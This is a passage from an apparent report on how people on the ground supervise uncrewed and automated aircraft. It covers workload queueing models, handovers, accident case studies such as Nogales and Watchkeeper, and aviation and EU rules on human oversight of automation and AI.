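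The team also had one operator manage two aircraft, one real and one simulated. This was a rehearsal with researchers as the operator and crew, not an experiment. Pop-up messages got in the way when the operator switched between aircraft, and the operator could easily lose track of the aircraft that wasn't selected. Politowicz and colleagues recommend switching with one click, marking the selected aircraft clearly, and making the operator confirm the selection before sending a command, so that a command to descend, for example, doesn't go to the wrong aircraft.

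### Fan-out

Researchers who study the control of several robots by one person have a simple formula for the largest manageable number, known as the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can safely go without attention. Interaction time is how long the supervisor must spend on it before it can fly unattended again. If an aircraft can go 27 minutes without attention and then needs three, the supervisor can attend to 27/3 = 9 others before returning to it, so the fan-out, the total number of aircraft one supervisor can handle, is ten.

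This assumes that the aircraft need attention one after another, that both times stay constant, that the supervisor switches instantly and never tires, and that every aircraft is equally demanding. The result is an upper limit that a supervisor could reach only by working without a pause. Real alerts arrive at random, so two or three may come together after a quiet half-hour.

### A queue of alerts

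Queueing theory allows for random arrivals. Suppose each aircraft raises an average of two alerts an hour, at random and independently of the others. One supervisor handles them in the order they arrive, taking three minutes each on average. With *n* aircraft, the alerts take up an average of 2*n* × 3 = 6*n* minutes of every hour, so the supervisor is busy for a fraction *ρ* = *n*/10 of the time.

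Suppose also that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. The average wait before the supervisor starts on an alert is then

*W* = 3 × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) minutes.

| Aircraft | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 45 s |
| 4 | 40% | 2 min |
| 6 | 60% | 4.5 min |
| 8 | 80% | 12 min |
| 9 | 90% | 27 min |
| 10 | 100% | No limit |

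Doubling the number of aircraft from four to eight makes alerts wait six times as long. At ten aircraft, alerts arrive on average exactly as fast as the supervisor can handle them. The supervisor can't make up time lost in quiet spells, so the backlog grows without limit over a long enough shift. Each aircraft goes 27 minutes between three-minute interruptions, so the fan-out is also ten.

These waits are tolerable for a request to change the route but not for an alert that must be answered within seconds. With four aircraft, the supervisor is busy 60 per cent less than the maximum, yet 37 per cent of alerts still wait more than 25 seconds, which is the entire time between a traffic warning and loss of well clear. Even with two aircraft, 18 per cent wait that long. In the case of the truck, the remote pilot had only 2.5 seconds, so an alert could not have waited in a queue at all.

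Letting urgent alerts interrupt less urgent ones removes most of this wait, because two urgent alerts seldom coincide. The supervisor still has to leave one problem, find the other aircraft on the screen and understand its situation. NASA's pilots needed about eight seconds to answer a traffic warning even when they had only one aircraft to think about. If one person supervises several aircraft, each aircraft should therefore respond to such alerts by itself and notify the supervisor afterwards.

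A few long alerts can increase the average wait even when the average handling time stays the same. Suppose 19 alerts in 20 take a minute and a half, and the last takes 31.5 minutes because the aircraft has to divert. The average handling time is still three minutes, but the average wait with four aircraft rises from 2 minutes to 5 minutes 45 seconds. While the supervisor helps the diverting aircraft, nobody looks after the other three. A trial without diversions would miss most of this delay.

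### Shared pools and handovers

Supervisors who share their aircraft can cover for one another, as in the FAA's "one pilot to many" arrangement. In the table, there are still four aircraft per supervisor, and each new alert goes to whichever supervisor is free.

| Supervisors sharing | Aircraft | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40% | 2 min |
| 2 | 8 | 23% | 34 s |
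| 5 | 20 | 6% | 4 s |

The gain from pooling is large because the five supervisors are seldom all busy at once. If one of them falls ill or has a broken screen, the other four can take all 20 aircraft with an average wait of about 16 seconds. If supervisors work alone, losing one leaves four aircraft unsupervised.

A drawback of sharing is that the free supervisor may know nothing about the aircraft that needs help. If catching up adds one minute to every alert, the average wait with two supervisors rises from 34 seconds to 95, and most of the benefit of sharing disappears. With five supervisors it rises to 17 seconds, which is still far shorter than the wait for one working alone. The one-minute figure is an assumption. The specialists in Brandt and colleagues' study caught up quickly on a well-designed station, but they dealt with one aircraft each, and the captain was there to answer questions.

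Designers also have to decide which aircraft to hand over in an emergency. SAFELAND's cruise operator gives the troubled aircraft to a colleague and keeps the other four. This takes one handover, but it happens in the middle of the emergency. In one of NASA's arrangements, the operator keeps the troubled aircraft and passes on the other nine. This avoids interrupting work on the emergency, but someone else has to accept nine aircraft at once. The experiment did not measure the workload of accepting them, because the software sent them to imaginary colleagues.

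Whether to hand an aircraft to another operator probably depends on how urgent the problem is. If the aircraft needs a decision within a minute, the person who already understands the problem should keep control. If the emergency will last an hour, a fresh specialist can take over after a proper briefing. In SAFELAND's procedure, the stand-by operator has to request control and accept it, so the two people agree who is flying. The aircraft should also confirm the change, because a broken link could leave each operator believing the other has control.

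Good records shorten the handover briefing. Operators at NASA's station could attach notes to a flight, for example about faulty equipment, and colour the call signs of aircraft with problems. The notes and colours stayed with the aircraft when it passed to the next operator. Politowicz and colleagues recommend a shared checklist that updates as each person completes an item. The incoming supervisor also needs to see which alerts a colleague has silenced, or a problem that somebody meant to return to could be forgotten at the change of shift.

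### When many aircraft fail together

The waits above apply only if the aircraft have problems independently. A satellite outage, a faulty software update or a storm over a busy airport affects many of them at once. If eight aircraft with one supervisor raise alerts together, and each alert takes exactly three minutes to handle, the last aircraft waits 21 minutes. At 90 knots, it flies more than 31 nautical miles in that time.

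Pooling supervisors helps less when many aircraft raise alerts at once than it does in normal operation. If all 20 aircraft in the pool of five supervisors raise an alert together, each supervisor has to handle four in turn. The last five aircraft wait nine minutes, and the average wait is four and a half minutes, compared with four seconds in normal operation. Adding another five supervisors with their own 20 aircraft would not help if the same failure affected all 40.

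A link failure is worse still, because every affected aircraft follows its preset plan at once, and the supervisors have to tell air traffic control what to expect from all of them. The plans may also conflict even if each is safe on its own, for instance if twenty aircraft all divert to the same airport.

Operators can make shared failures less likely by spreading their aircraft over different satellite networks and updating the software on a few aircraft first. The station can group identical alerts, so that a supervisor reads "link lost, 8 aircraft" once and can then concentrate on the one that is low on fuel. Sending one command to the whole group would also save time, but a mistake would affect every aircraft in it. Airlines can keep supervisors on standby, but the number they need depends on the largest failure they plan for, not on the average number of alerts. In a larger failure,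 each aircraft has to be able to finish its flight without help.

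## Accidents and operating experience

A Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 had a preset plan to fly on its own if its control link broke. It could not follow the plan because its engine had stopped, which the people on the ground did not realise when they cut the link. The pilot had never rehearsed such a failure in a simulator because none was available for the Predator B.

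Investigators can often reconstruct to the second what an aircraft's systems registered and what information reached the ground. It is harder to establish what people understood, because investigators rely on what those people remember and are willing to say.

### A camera setting that stopped an engine

US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft and used it to watch the Mexican border. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, employed the pilot, who flew it from a remote pilot station at Libby Army Airfield. The station had two nearly identical consoles, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in its *Brief of Accident* (2007). The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the aircraft's camera from the second. The pilot could fly the aircraft from either console, so some levers, including the condition lever, had two functions.

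| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel on | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel off | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the airflow) | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. If the pilot then took control from that console without moving the lever forward, the engine would stop. To prevent this, the checklist required crews to match the second console's controls to the first before switching, with a pilot in each seat ready to switch back.

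The pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 a.m. Shortly afterward, the first console's lower screen went blank and came back with frozen data. A status screen on the second console showed that the first had locked up, so the station did report the original fault. The pilot asked the agent to move and phoned his former instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. He then switched consoles without using the checklist, and the station recorded the events that followed. He later told investigators that he had been in a "hurry".

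| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | Lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | Engine-out warning appears on the pilot's display |
| 03:33:15 | Camera picture stops |
| 03:33:48 | Speed warning; the nose pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | Aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All data and video stop |

The correct warning appeared four seconds after the switch and two minutes before the data stopped. It came with a tone, but the station used the same tone for every warning, and the technician in the room thought it meant that the aircraft had lost its satellite backup link. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too. This was a reasonable guess so soon after the first one froze, and it may have given him a reason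 to disregard the display.

The technician then switched off the ground transmitter so the aircraft would start its lost-link plan and climb. He and the pilot each described this as their own idea. Switching off the transmitter removed the crew's best chance of restarting the stopped engine, which could restart only with the lever forward. It would have been a sensible response to two frozen consoles and a healthy aircraft. The instructor arrived shortly afterwards, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong position. The aircraft glided for about 17 minutes in all, but it soon dropped below the station's radio line of sight, and nobody could contact it again.

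The aircraft had backups for a lost link and a stopped engine, but the same lever disabled both. Without the engine, the aircraft switched off equipment, including the satellite link, to save its battery. The automatic ignition worked only when the satellite equipment was working, so the engine could not restart itself.

Air traffic controllers were also mistaken, expecting the aircraft to follow its usual lost-link route at 15,000 feet. The pilot could not tell them where it was. He reported the lost link at 03:40, about five minutes after the data stopped. The FAA's authorisation also required him to give the controllers the details of the plan, but he did not. The controllers closed the airspace from 15,000 feet down to the ground. The aircraft hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house, but no one was hurt.

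The NTSB found that the probable causes were the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor, whom Customs and Border Protection had required to be in the station. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training had left out the module on handing over control in flight.

The contributing factors predated the flight. A log in the station listed 16 lock-ups in about 19 weeks, with no explanation for any of them. The consoles had also failed before this flight, and the technician had got them working by swapping the processor cards between them. If one card was faulty, the swap only moved it to the other console.

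The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists the 22 recommendations that came out of the investigation. One is to provide adequate visual and sound indications of critical faults, such as engine failures and locked consoles, ranked by urgency. Others are to provide a backup pilot, a way to restart the engine during a lost link, and changes to prevent accidental shutdowns. Preventing accidental shutdowns would probably have helped most at Nogales, because the warning would have been unnecessary if the console could not take control with the fuel lever off. A distinctive sound might have corrected the technician, but it is less certain that it would have convinced a pilot who thought his display had frozen.

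Some small-drone operations also rely on people to match the settings on two controllers. CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting programme, describes one in which the remote pilot was some miles from the landing site. He and a second pilot matched their settings by hand, coordinating over two-way radios.

### When the pilot should cut the link

Fifteen years after Nogales, an American crew faced another locked workstation and made the opposite mistake. Marchbank describes the accident in *The unseen hand*, drawing on the US Air Force's investigation. In August 2021, a Global Hawk's workstation locked up 14 hours into a flight. The aircraft had a preset plan to return to base after such a failure, but the remote pilot did not cut the link, so it arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The investigators concluded that it would have made a normal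 approach if the pilot had cut the link.

A rule to cut the link whenever a console freezes would have saved the Global Hawk but not the Predator. The right choice depends on whether the aircraft can still fly its plan, which a frozen screen cannot show. A small independent display of engine power, altitude and link status would let the pilot check before cutting the link. At Nogales, a second, mobile station ran throughout the flight, but nobody turned to it until the technician had cut the link.

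Sometimes the crew understand the alert and still lose the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force investigated the loss of a $23.6 million MQ-9A, a military version of the Predator B, in August 2025. The engine failed on the way back from a 19-hour mission, the first since mechanics had replaced the engine. Five seconds later the aircraft began the first of two automatic restart attempts. Both failed, as did the manual restart the crew attempted while following their checklist. The loss is weak evidence against remote oversight, because a pilot on board would have faced the same engine failure.

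### Watchkeeper and the go-around

The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone made by Thales, lands automatically, so its computer has to detect when the aircraft touches the ground. On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper WK050 touched down too far along the runway at West Wales Airport in Aberporth, and the computer failed to register the landing. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019), the computer abandoned the landing near the end of the runway, raised the engine power and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at a height of 12 metres, and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree near a school.

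The official investigation found that the aircraft would have completed its go-around if the crew had done nothing, and that they could then have commanded another approach. *Pilot error brought down the Armies Watchkeeper*, a thread on a pilots' forum, reproduces the technology site The Register's quotation of this finding, which includes the words "Had no action been taken by the crew". Forces News paraphrased the finding as saying that the crew should have taken control, which reverses its meaning.

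The Register thought the crew had become confused. The quoted passages do not show what was on their screens, but the order of events suggests how this could have happened. The aircraft had touched the runway, so a crew who believed it had landed would have seen its engine unexpectedly go to full power. Cutting the engine makes sense if an aircraft is running away on the ground, but not if it is already climbing. A message such as GOING AROUND – LANDING NOT DETECTED would have told the crew what the aircraft was doing and why. It would have had to appear before the engine went to full power, because a pilot who already sees an emergency may not stop to read.

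The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted report after a freedom of information request. The ministry withheld some material to protect its contractors' technical details, which limits what outsiders can learn about the design. Thales told Forces News that it had already addressed the vast majority of the report's recommendations.

The opposite error occurred on an earlier Watchkeeper, WK031, in 2014. Turbulence led its computer to register a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air. The computer pushed the nose down, as it would to slow the aircraft on a runway, and the aircraft dived into the ground. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that the landing system also indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed. They learned of the accident from a "crash" call on the tower's radio frequency. The message had reached the ground station without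 a fault, but it was false, and the crew had no reason to question it. A camera beside the runway would have shown them at once that the aircraft had not landed.

The crew of WK031 had engaged an override to land the aircraft before a storm arrived. Another crew engaged an override at Boscombe Down in November 2015, after WK006 had twice failed to land. That aircraft hit the runway with its nose 35 degrees down, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). A crew may assume the automation is overcautious when an aircraft repeatedly fails to land, but the failures can equally mean that something is wrong. The station should therefore show the pilot which checks an override turns off.

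Two more Watchkeepers crashed in 2017. Janes reports that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, the former head of Britain's Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked and for the "disproportionate level of complexity" they had given its crews. The crew of WK050 did cut the engine, but his criticism makes it harder to accept the forum's headline as the whole explanation.

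### Two delivery drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Workers had put the crane up between 7.30 and 8 that morning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. An obstacle map from the day before would therefore not have shown it. The crane operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was investigating when the second drone struck.

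The first drone climbed away from Amazon's delivery centre at 9:47:24, turned east, and stopped sending data at 9:49:03, when it was about 200 feet above the ground and 150 feet short of the crane (NTSB, 2025). The second collision came at about 9:58, according to a separate NTSB (2025) record. If the second drone flew the same route at the same speed, it took off about seven minutes after the first stopped sending data. In that case, a supervisor could have prevented the second collision by keeping the drone on the ground.

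The flight track shows when the data stopped, but not whether an Amazon supervisor received an alert or what it said. An alert reading "Data lost" would have been correct, but would have suggested a radio fault as readily as a collision. The crane operator had the best information but no direct way to stop the next drone. Even without a supervisor knowing about the crane, the software could close the area around any drone that stops sending data in flight until a person has found out why. Radio faults would then delay some parcels unnecessarily, but that is a minor drawback.

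Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and, having completed an internal review, planned to resume them the day after that (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The NTSB's record of the second collision is a factual report, which sets out events and leaves the cause to a later document.

Amazon had wrecked another MK30 in February 2025 at Pendleton, Oregon, while testing its response to hazards at a delivery site. The testers placed a cart in the delivery area, and as the MK30 hovered above it, another employee deliberately flew a second drone overhead. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classes the accident as a collision with terrain or an object. With one hazard below the aircraft and another above it, neither descending nor climbing was clearly safe. People on the ground had arranged both hazards, so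 the test shows little about how a supervisor would respond to an unexpected one.

### An alert added after the crash

An alert was missing, or at least unclear, on a fixed-wing test drone that crashed on Salisbury Plain in England in December 2025. The report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), relies on a form the pilot submitted. The drone was testing a navigation module that used camera images and was supposed to switch to other sources, such as GPS, if necessary. A fault prevented the switch. Shortly after launch, the ground station lost command and control of the drone, which flew out of its geofence, the boundary its software was meant to keep it within.

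The operator on the ground could not restore accurate navigation but could still end the flight. After confirming that the drone was not over a populated area, the operator commanded it to come down. It fell vertically to the ground and was destroyed. This intervention depended on knowing where the drone was after its navigation had failed, and the AAIB does not say how the operator confirmed its position. A person could do this by eye if the drone was close enough, but over a longer distance the station would need a second source of position data that did not pass through the faulty module.

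The company has since changed the display to give the remote pilot a clear alert when position data look wrong. It has also moved the fallback between navigation sources into the flight control system, so a fault in the test module should no longer block it. The second change matters more because it can correct the fault before the pilot has to decide whether to destroy the aircraft.

### What controllers heard from Autoland

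On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots on board landed automatically in Colorado using Garmin Autoland, which can choose an airport, fly there and land. The aircraft also transmitted radio messages explaining its actions to people on the ground. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, calls it the system's first activation in service. The aircraft left Aspen at 1:43 p.m. and landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, at 2:19 p.m., according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

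NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport* describes tower recordings in which a controller first mentions a King Air with an emergency. About six minutes later, a synthetic voice from the aircraft gives its registration, the runway and a reason for the landing.

| What the aircraft broadcast | What was happening |
|---|---|
| Registration N479BR | Correct |
| Emergency automatic landing on runway 30 | Correct |
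| Pilot incapacitation | Two pilots on board, wearing oxygen masks |

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later issued a statement giving a different account. Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) summarises it. According to the operator, the cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their masks. The system automatically began an emergency descent, and the pilots let Autoland continue. Early reports had repeated the broadcast. The headline of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* still refers to incapacitation, although an update below it states that the crew consciously decided to let Autoland continue.

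The controllers therefore knew what the aircraft was about to do, so they could keep the runway clear. They could not tell from the synthetic voice whether anyone on board was awake, what had gone wrong, or whether a pilot might take over partway through the approach. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), and the automated system cannot answer questions, so the controllers had no way to ask.

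The false part of the message probably did no harm, because controllers would have cleared the runway in any case. In a different emergency, a controller who believes that nobody on board can fly may stop calling the crew, or tell rescuers to expect a stroke patient when the problem is smoke. Autoland can start by itself when it calculates that the pilot is unable to fly, and passengers can also start it with a button. "Emergency autoland, pilot status unknown" would have been accurate in all of these cases.

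A remote copilot could have done more than the controllers. With a cockpit camera, the copilot could have seen two people in masks, and with a control link, could have changed the runway. Even a camera would leave some doubt about the crew's condition, because a pilot short of oxygen can look and feel well while thinking badly. The account of their condition also comes from their employer. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quotes the NTSB as saying it was still collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation.

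### Rescues and uneventful flights

The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save £2.5m drone helicopter* (2026) is one of the few detailed published accounts of a person saving an uncrewed aircraft. A Peregrine, a 200-kilogram helicopter drone, was hovering autonomously at about 60 feet off the stern of HMS Lancaster in the Gulf of Oman when a computer error sent it towards the sea. Lieutenant Commander Hill says he saw it drop "almost out of the corner of my eye". He took manual control, and the drone stopped one or two feet above the water.

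An object in free fall covers 60 feet in 1.9 seconds. The drone may have fallen more slowly, but Hill must have had only a few seconds to act. He saved it because he could see it and the crew were already in position to land it by hand. Sending an alert down and a command back over a geostationary satellite would have taken at least half a second. The rescue is good evidence for keeping a person at the controls near the ship, but it does not show that someone on another continent could do the same.

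Flights without an emergency are usually less well documented. *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (AirPro News, 2026) reports that Elroy Air demonstrated a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft that takes off vertically in Louisiana in August 2026, under a federal programme for trying out such aircraft. "Remotely piloted" means that the pilot was not on board, but it could describe someone who steered the aircraft, approved each step, or only watched a screen.

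To use such a flight as evidence about oversight, an outsider would need to know how many alerts the remote pilot received, how many commands were unplanned, and how long each took. Joby's statement that its safety pilot made no control inputs on the way across the United States is useful, but it doesn't cover what the remote pilot did. Some interventions are a normal part of the remote pilot's job, such as changing the route around a storm. A company that advertises "zero interventions" gives its pilots a reason to wait too long before intervening.

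### From cases to rates

A single accident is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The Nogales accident proved that a trained crew can mistake an engine failure for a lost satellite link.

Published cases give a distorted idea of how often people on the ground succeed. Let *q* be the share of emergencies that the person on the ground resolves, *s* the probability that a success becomes public and *r* the probability that a failure does. The share of successes among the published cases is then

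*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*).

Published reports can misrepresent how often remote pilots resolve emergencies. Suppose they resolve 99 per cent, and reports are published on every failure but only one success in a thousand. Only 9 per cent of the published cases would be successes, and a reader would conclude that remote pilots nearly always fail. Published cases can also make remote pilots look more successful than they are, when companies publicise rescues and settle failures quietly.

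Small failures can also go without an official report. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* covers an event that caused only minor damage. How badly a drone is damaged may depend on what it happens to hit, so the investigated accidents are not a fair sample of the failures.

The Nogales log is unusual because it includes some lock-ups that led to nothing worse. Of the 16 it listed, at most one led to the loss of the aircraft. Some of the others may have happened on the ground, and the log contains no explanation for them, so one in 16 is not a usable estimate of the risk. The log does show that crews had dealt with frozen consoles before, which may be why nobody had treated them as urgent.

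When there are few accidents, even known flight hours give only a rough estimate of the accident rate. The Predator had flown 1,217 hours when it crashed. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one accident per 220 hours to one per 48,000 hours. This range is too pessimistic, because the aircraft was included only because it crashed. For Watchkeeper, Forces News gives five losses from a fleet of 54. Without the hours flown, it is impossible to tell whether those losses reflect a high accident rate or heavy use. Five losses would mean one per 1,000 hours if the fleet had flown 5,000 hours, but one per 10,000 if it had flown 50,000.

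Analysts can sort large numbers of accidents by cause, for instance with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers causes from pilots' slips to managers' decisions. The resulting percentages depend heavily on the coding rules. The Nogales accident could count as pilot error (the skipped checklist), poor design (the lever with two functions), poor maintenance (the unexplained lock-ups) or poor supervision (the absent instructor). If a study allows only one cause per accident, the analyst has to choose between these. If it allows several, the percentages add up to more than 100, and "human error in 60 per cent of accidents" does not mean that equipment caused the other 40. Under either rule, the data still lack flight hours and unreported rescues.

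Hindsight also makes the right alert look obvious. The table of events at Nogales lists "engine-out warning" on its own line, directly below the entry for the lever that caused it. The pilot received that warning on a console he had just sat down at, moments after another had frozen, while a tone sounded that could have meant many things. He may not have noticed the warning. Investigators could test how much hindsight affects their view of an alert. The NTSB had the station's recordings, so it could have played the two minutes after the switch of consoles to pilots who did not know the case and asked them what was wrong with the aircraft.

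## What aviation rules require of the human overseer

The NTSB could list the instructor's absence as one of the causes of the Nogales crash because Customs and Border Protection had required him to be there. Few rules for people who oversee aircraft from the ground are as specific. Some of the most important rules are still proposals, and some flights depend on waivers granted to a single company.

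### One person, one small drone

Part 107 of the US aviation regulations covers drones that weigh less than 55 pounds. Under 14 CFR 107.35, a person may fly only one of them at a time, and the same limit applies to acting as remote pilot in command or visual observer. The FAA can waive this limit, as it does for drone light shows.

Other sections of Part 107 require that the crew be able to see the drone without binoculars. The remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight, has the final say over it, and must be able to direct the drone well enough to comply with the rules. To qualify, a new pilot takes a written test but no flight test.

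These rules are written for a pilot who can see the aircraft and its surroundings directly. If a small drone's camera misses a crane, the pilot may still see it, so safety does not depend on an onboard alert.

A Caravan is far too heavy for Part 107, so the general operating rules apply. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. The rule makes no exception for a pilot on the ground. A remote pilot in command therefore has the same responsibility as a cockpit pilot, but has fewer cues and a slower connection to the controls.

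### The Part 108 proposal

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. An executive order set a deadline of April 2026 for the final rule (DLA Piper, 2025, *FAA Proposes Comprehensive BVLOS UAS Regulatory Framework*), which the FAA missed. The FAA submitted the rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text may therefore differ from the proposal described here.

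The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, that fly no higher than 400 feet. A fully loaded Caravan weighs more than six times as much. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two new roles:

- The operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including whether the staff are properly trained and the flights follow the rules.
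- A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep the flight safe.

Neither would need a pilot certificate. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* notes that operators would designate flight coordinators "as needed". SkyTrade's guide interprets this as only when the manufacturer's instructions require one. If that is right, a manufacturer could decide that nobody has to watch a particular drone. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones at once, so the proposal sets no general limit to replace the one in 107.35.

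A flight coordinator would send high-level commands through the automation, not steer by hand. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected because a human could no longer step in as a last resort. The objection is strongest for flights close to the pilot, as when Lieutenant Commander Hill saved the Royal Navy's Peregrine by hand. Over a slow link, where hand steering works badly, a few well-chosen commands could be enough.

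The coordinator might also have limited information about traffic. Part 108 drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. Aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to the drones, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A coordinator might get no alert about an aircraft that is not broadcasting, and its pilot might not see a small drone in time to avoid it. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

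Operators would have to report each drone's flight hours, which accident files lack, as well as unplanned landings and losses of control or communication. The FAA's fact sheet doesn't list a requirement to report alerts or successful interventions.

### Waivers and the Skyways flight

Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 lets the agency waive any of its regulations for certain drone flights. The FAA set out how it would use this power in a notice of 1 April 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). A company must show that its flights would not reduce safety, or would be as safe as flights under the waived rule, but unlike an applicant for an ordinary exemption, it does not have to show that they would benefit the public.

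The FAA may grant a waiver if the flights have little effect on the public, serve an important but infrequent purpose such as disaster relief, involve a new kind of technology or operation, or would be safer under a waiver. Applicants should submit documents such as emergency procedures, a training programme and a risk analysis. The requirements for the human overseer may therefore be in a company's own manuals, where outsiders are unlikely to see them.

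In November 2026 the FAA used section 927 to authorise a flight by Skyways, which makes uncrewed cargo aircraft. The authorisation allows the company's V2 aircraft to fly from a Shell site in Gibson, Louisiana, to a Shell platform in the Gulf, inspecting a pipeline route and simulating a delivery. RTTNews (2026) describes the aircraft as autonomous and the authorisation as the first of its kind. The account gives no details of who oversees the flight, what alerts that person receives or which commands they can give, so it is not evidence of whether the flight is well supervised.

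### ICAO's standards

International law has covered pilotless aircraft since the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under Article 8, they need special permission from each country they fly over, and that country must ensure they are controlled so that they don't endanger civil aircraft.

ICAO has since written detailed standards for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. Its standards for remote pilot licences have applied since November 2022, and those for operating the aircraft and for the control link apply from 26 November 2026. All of these bind countries, which put them into national law or notify ICAO of any differences. A cargo flight within California would follow US rules.

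ICAO separates remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones, which it defines as aircraft that do not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. The new standards cover remotely piloted aircraft, so they assume somebody can intervene. They are most specific about the control link. They do not specify how an alert about a truck on the runway should look or how long before impact it should arrive.

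European law also assumes that the remote pilot can intervene. Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 defines a remote pilot as the person responsible for safe flight who, when the aircraft flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change it "at any time". Under a literal reading, nobody can meet this definition while the control link is lost. Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which covers drone flights, uses the term "autonomous operation" for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene.

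### Rules for trained models

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a non-binding plan. It treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible, and advises against describing it as if it were a person. It also separates models that stop learning before they enter service from models that continue to learn in use. A remote pilot who has learned when a fixed model tends to fail can keep using that knowledge, but if the model changes, the knowledge may become out of date without any sign on the screen.

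EASA sorts AI systems by how they divide authority between human and machine. The table follows EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, except for the truck on the runway, which is an added example.

| Level | What the software does | Human authority | In the truck example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Reports a vehicle on the runway |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggests a go-around |
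| 2A | Carries out a decision the human directs | Full | Goes around once the pilot agrees |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Goes around unless the pilot, who is watching, cancels |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the human if needed | Limited | Handles the landing and calls the pilot only if it cannot cope |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Goes around, and nobody on the ground can change this |

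Level 3A depends most on alerts because the human is not expected to be watching when one arrives. A camera model gives no sign when it misses a truck, so a level 3A system needs a separate way to detect such failures.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They cover levels 1 and 2, but not level 3, where the human has the least control. They include requirements for how people work with the software, training data and testing. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation, but does not appear to have adopted either proposal. For now, manufacturers can use the specifications as a guide to what EASA is likely to require.

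### The EU AI Act

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, resist automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely.

Article 14 does not directly bind the maker of an uncrewed aircraft. Section B of Annex I lists products that remain under their own safety laws, and Article 2(2) exempts these products from most of the Act, including Article 14. The list includes uncrewed aircraft and the equipment that controls them remotely, as far as EU aviation law covers their design, production and sale.

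Article 14 can still influence aviation rules. The Act amends Regulation 2018/1139 to make the European Commission take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. "Take into account" leaves room to adapt a requirement, which is sensible because an aircraft in flight needs a command that takes it somewhere safe, rather than a "stop" button that halts it like a factory machine.

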